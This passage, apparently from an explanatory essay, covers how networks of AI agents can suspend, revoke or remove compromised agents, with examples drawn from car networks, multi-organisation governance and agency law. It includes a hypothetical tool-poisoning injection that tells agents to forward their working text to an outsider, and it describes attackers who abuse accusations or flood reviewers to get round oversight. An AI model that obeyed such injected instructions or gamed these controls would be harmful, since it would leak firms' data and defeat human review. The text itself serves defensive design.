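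This calculation favours voting because it assumes that every honest agent recognises the attack. If only two of the three honest agents had noticed, they would lose even if they moved first. Moore and colleagues add that when nodes lack evidence that everybody can verify, more than two-thirds of them generally have to be honest, which means at least five in a group of six. Votes should also expire, because mistaken accusations spread over an agent's lifetime can otherwise reach the same total as a burst on one day.

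Another proposal is to reverse the vote, so that each node has to collect approvals from its neighbours at regular intervals and drops out if it can't collect enough. Honest nodes then don't have to organise a vote against a bad one, though colluders can still approve each other. In a simpler version, every node publishes a list of the neighbours it trusts, and each node that reads these lists applies its own standard. A cautious node might shun a neighbour as soon as one other node stops listing it, while a less cautious one might continue to deal with it as long as two nodes still list it. No single vote can then expel an honest agent from the whole network, but one false accuser can still make its most cautious partners shun it.

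### Making an accusation expensive

Voting takes time because the accusers have to agree. Clulow and Moore, in *Suicide for the Common Good*, suggested letting a single node remove another if it also gives up its own place in the network. The accuser broadcasts a signed note naming itself and the accused, and the other nodes then ignore both. A malicious node can still make a false accusation, but the attacker loses a node each time.

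Stinger adapts this idea to cars. The accusing car and the accused car both temporarily lose the right to send warnings, but they can still receive them. In simulations of city traffic, Moore, Raya and colleagues found that Stinger removed bad cars much faster than LEAVE and worked better in dense traffic. LEAVE excluded fewer honest cars when the attacker controlled several cars, and it handled detection errors better. They therefore proposed that cars choose between the two methods according to conditions.

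A network can also run out of accusers, because a car that has given up its right to be heard to accuse one attacker can't warn the same neighbours about the next. *A study on certificate revocation in mobile ad hoc networks* describes a related scheme in which fewer and fewer nodes could make accusations, until the network could no longer remove malicious nodes promptly. The paper proposes using a threshold to restore a node's right to accuse.

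Having to sacrifice the accuser would deter attackers less in a network of AI agents, because an attacker who has infected somebody else's agent loses nothing of its own. In the office, the three infected agents could each accuse a healthy one, and the firm would lose all six. Attackers who can create fake identities have even less to lose, which is why Moore, Clulow and colleagues confined their proposals to networks that can limit such identities, for example by charging for entry.

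### When nobody owns the whole network

Reid and colleagues distinguish between networks that one organisation governs, networks where several organisations share an agreement, and open environments with no common authority. In the first, the owner can stop every agent. Stopping agents is harder in the other two, as the paper's example of a shared tool shows.

Agents at many organisations use a server maintained by volunteers, perhaps to look up market data or regulations. An attacker adds an update that looks routine. The tool still returns the right data, but it now adds instructions, such as to forward the agent's working text to an outside address. Some agents follow them. Others summarise the answer for a colleague or a partner firm's agent and include the instructions in the summary. Within hours, agents are following the instructions at dozens of organisations that have no dealings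 with one another.

This hypothetical example shows how the power to act is divided. The registry that lists the tool can withdraw it, and the server's operator can repair or close the server, but neither can clean an agent at another firm. That firm can clean its own agents, but it may not know where the instructions came from or which partners received them.

Someone therefore has to tell the others. For organisations with a shared agreement, Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reporting and a joint response plan that everyone accepts in advance. Each organisation would also sign the log of its agents' actions, so that investigators could combine the logs. In the tool example, the notice would have to reach the tool's publisher, the registry, every organisation whose agents had called the tool, and any partners that had received its output from those agents.

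Even a prompt notice may come after a deal that one side can't undo. In another of their examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period before deals become final would have given the buyer time to intervene.

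An open environment may have no agreement and no dispute process. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt an infection that spreads through shared infrastructure. A halt would have to work across platforms, and operators have no forum for coordinating one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted honest businesses.

Each organisation can still act within its own boundary. It can stop its agents from calling the tool, refuse messages from agents that still use it, and publish a warning. It needs nobody's permission to take these steps, and if it is wrong about the tool, it mainly harms itself and its partners.

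### A revoked agent can still bind its owner

Suppose the mail agent has ordered supplies from the same shop for a year. At 12:32 the firm revokes the agent's authority, and at 13:00 the agent orders $3,000 of toner. The shop doesn't know about the revocation and ships the order.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, under common law, a firm that revokes an agent's authority may still be bound by the agent's later deals with people who act in good faith and without notice of the revocation. Revocation ends the agent's actual authority, meaning what the firm has permitted it to do. It does not by itself end the agent's ostensible authority, which arises because the firm has presented the agent to others as authorised. The paper cites the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law and *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879 in which a man's insanity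 had ended his agent's authority, but he remained bound to a trader who had not been told.

A nineteenth-century case about a human agent doesn't settle how courts will treat software, and countries outside the common-law tradition have their own rules. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, and suggest that a verified link between an agent and its owner could serve as evidence that the agent made a contract on the owner's behalf. Without such a link, the shop might first have to prove that the agent was acting for the firm. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. That decision also supports holding the owner liable, though it did not concern a revoked agent. Blycha and colleagues have a reason to stress the legal gap, because they propose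 their own registry system as the remedy.

The firm should in any case notify the agent's regular suppliers directly. Blycha and colleagues propose contracts under which a recorded revocation counts as notice and the supplier must check an agent's authority before acting. A supplier that ignored a failed check would then struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. For anyone without such a contract, whether a registry entry counts as notice depends on legislation.

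Their contracts can also require notice, or time to fix a breach, before revocation takes effect. This protects partners who depend on the agent, but a 24-hour period would let a malicious agent keep operating for another day, so the firm would need a separate right to suspend the agent immediately.

### Automatic suspension and human review

The case for automatic removal is speed. The office's mail agent kept sending messages while the administrator checked the logs. According to Blycha and colleagues, NVIDIA states that its monitoring hardware can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its permitted boundary.

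The case for human review is that automatic systems make mistakes, and that most alarms can be false when malicious agents are rare. An honest owner whose agent is removed may lose half-finished work, miss payments and have to explain the interruption to customers. Reid and colleagues imagine a marketplace that tries to prevent price-fixing by automatically suspending sellers' agents when their prices rise together. Honest sellers could trigger the rule if their common supplier raised its prices.

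A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to suspend first and review later. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged agent is harmful, $H$ the damage a harmful agent does per hour, and $L$ the hourly loss from suspending a healthy one. Suspension during the review is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{L} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If only one flag in eleven is correct, removing every flagged agent is justified only if a harmful agent does more than ten times as much damage per hour as a healthy agent's absence would. A harmful agent that can send out customer files probably does that much damage, but one that can only propose meeting times may not.

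Reviews also form a queue. If a platform flags 110 agents and each review takes ten minutes, one reviewer needs more than 18 hours. Blycha and colleagues would let an operator narrow an agent's powers when stopping it completely would cause a large loss. The agent might keep reading mail, for example, but lose the ability to pay bills. If the operator suspects an infection, the ability to message other agents should be among the first powers the operator removes.

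Owners can write some of their judgement as rules that software checks before each action, and doubtful cases can go to a person. The rules won't cover whatever their author didn't foresee. For example, Blycha and colleagues note that a spending limit and a list of approved partners would not stop an agent from misleading customers about prices.

Reid and colleagues advise hiding the exact thresholds that trigger some automatic brakes, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But this secrecy makes appeals harder, because an owner can't contest a suspension without knowing the reason for it. A platform could show the owner the evidence in their case while keeping the threshold secret.

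The car networks already combined the two approaches: neighbours could quickly exclude a car for a time, while the authority made a slower decision. For AI agents, software could suspend the suspect and save its unfinished work, so that an agent found to be healthy can resume where it stopped. A person would then review the case using evidence other than the original alarm, and only that person could order de-registration. The owner needs to hear about the suspension and have a way to reply. Chan and colleagues note that a platform can link an agent to a verified owner without making the owner's name public. Xu wants operators to record the reason for each intervention, who carried it out and how far its effects reached. An appeal would need these records.

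The platform also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a suspension in time. If suspensions lapse automatically, honest agents return to work even when the reviewers are overwhelmed. But an attacker could then flood the reviewers with false accusations and wait for its own agent to be released. A safer rule would let suspensions lapse only for agents that can't move money or sensitive data, and keep the others suspended until a person reviews their cases.
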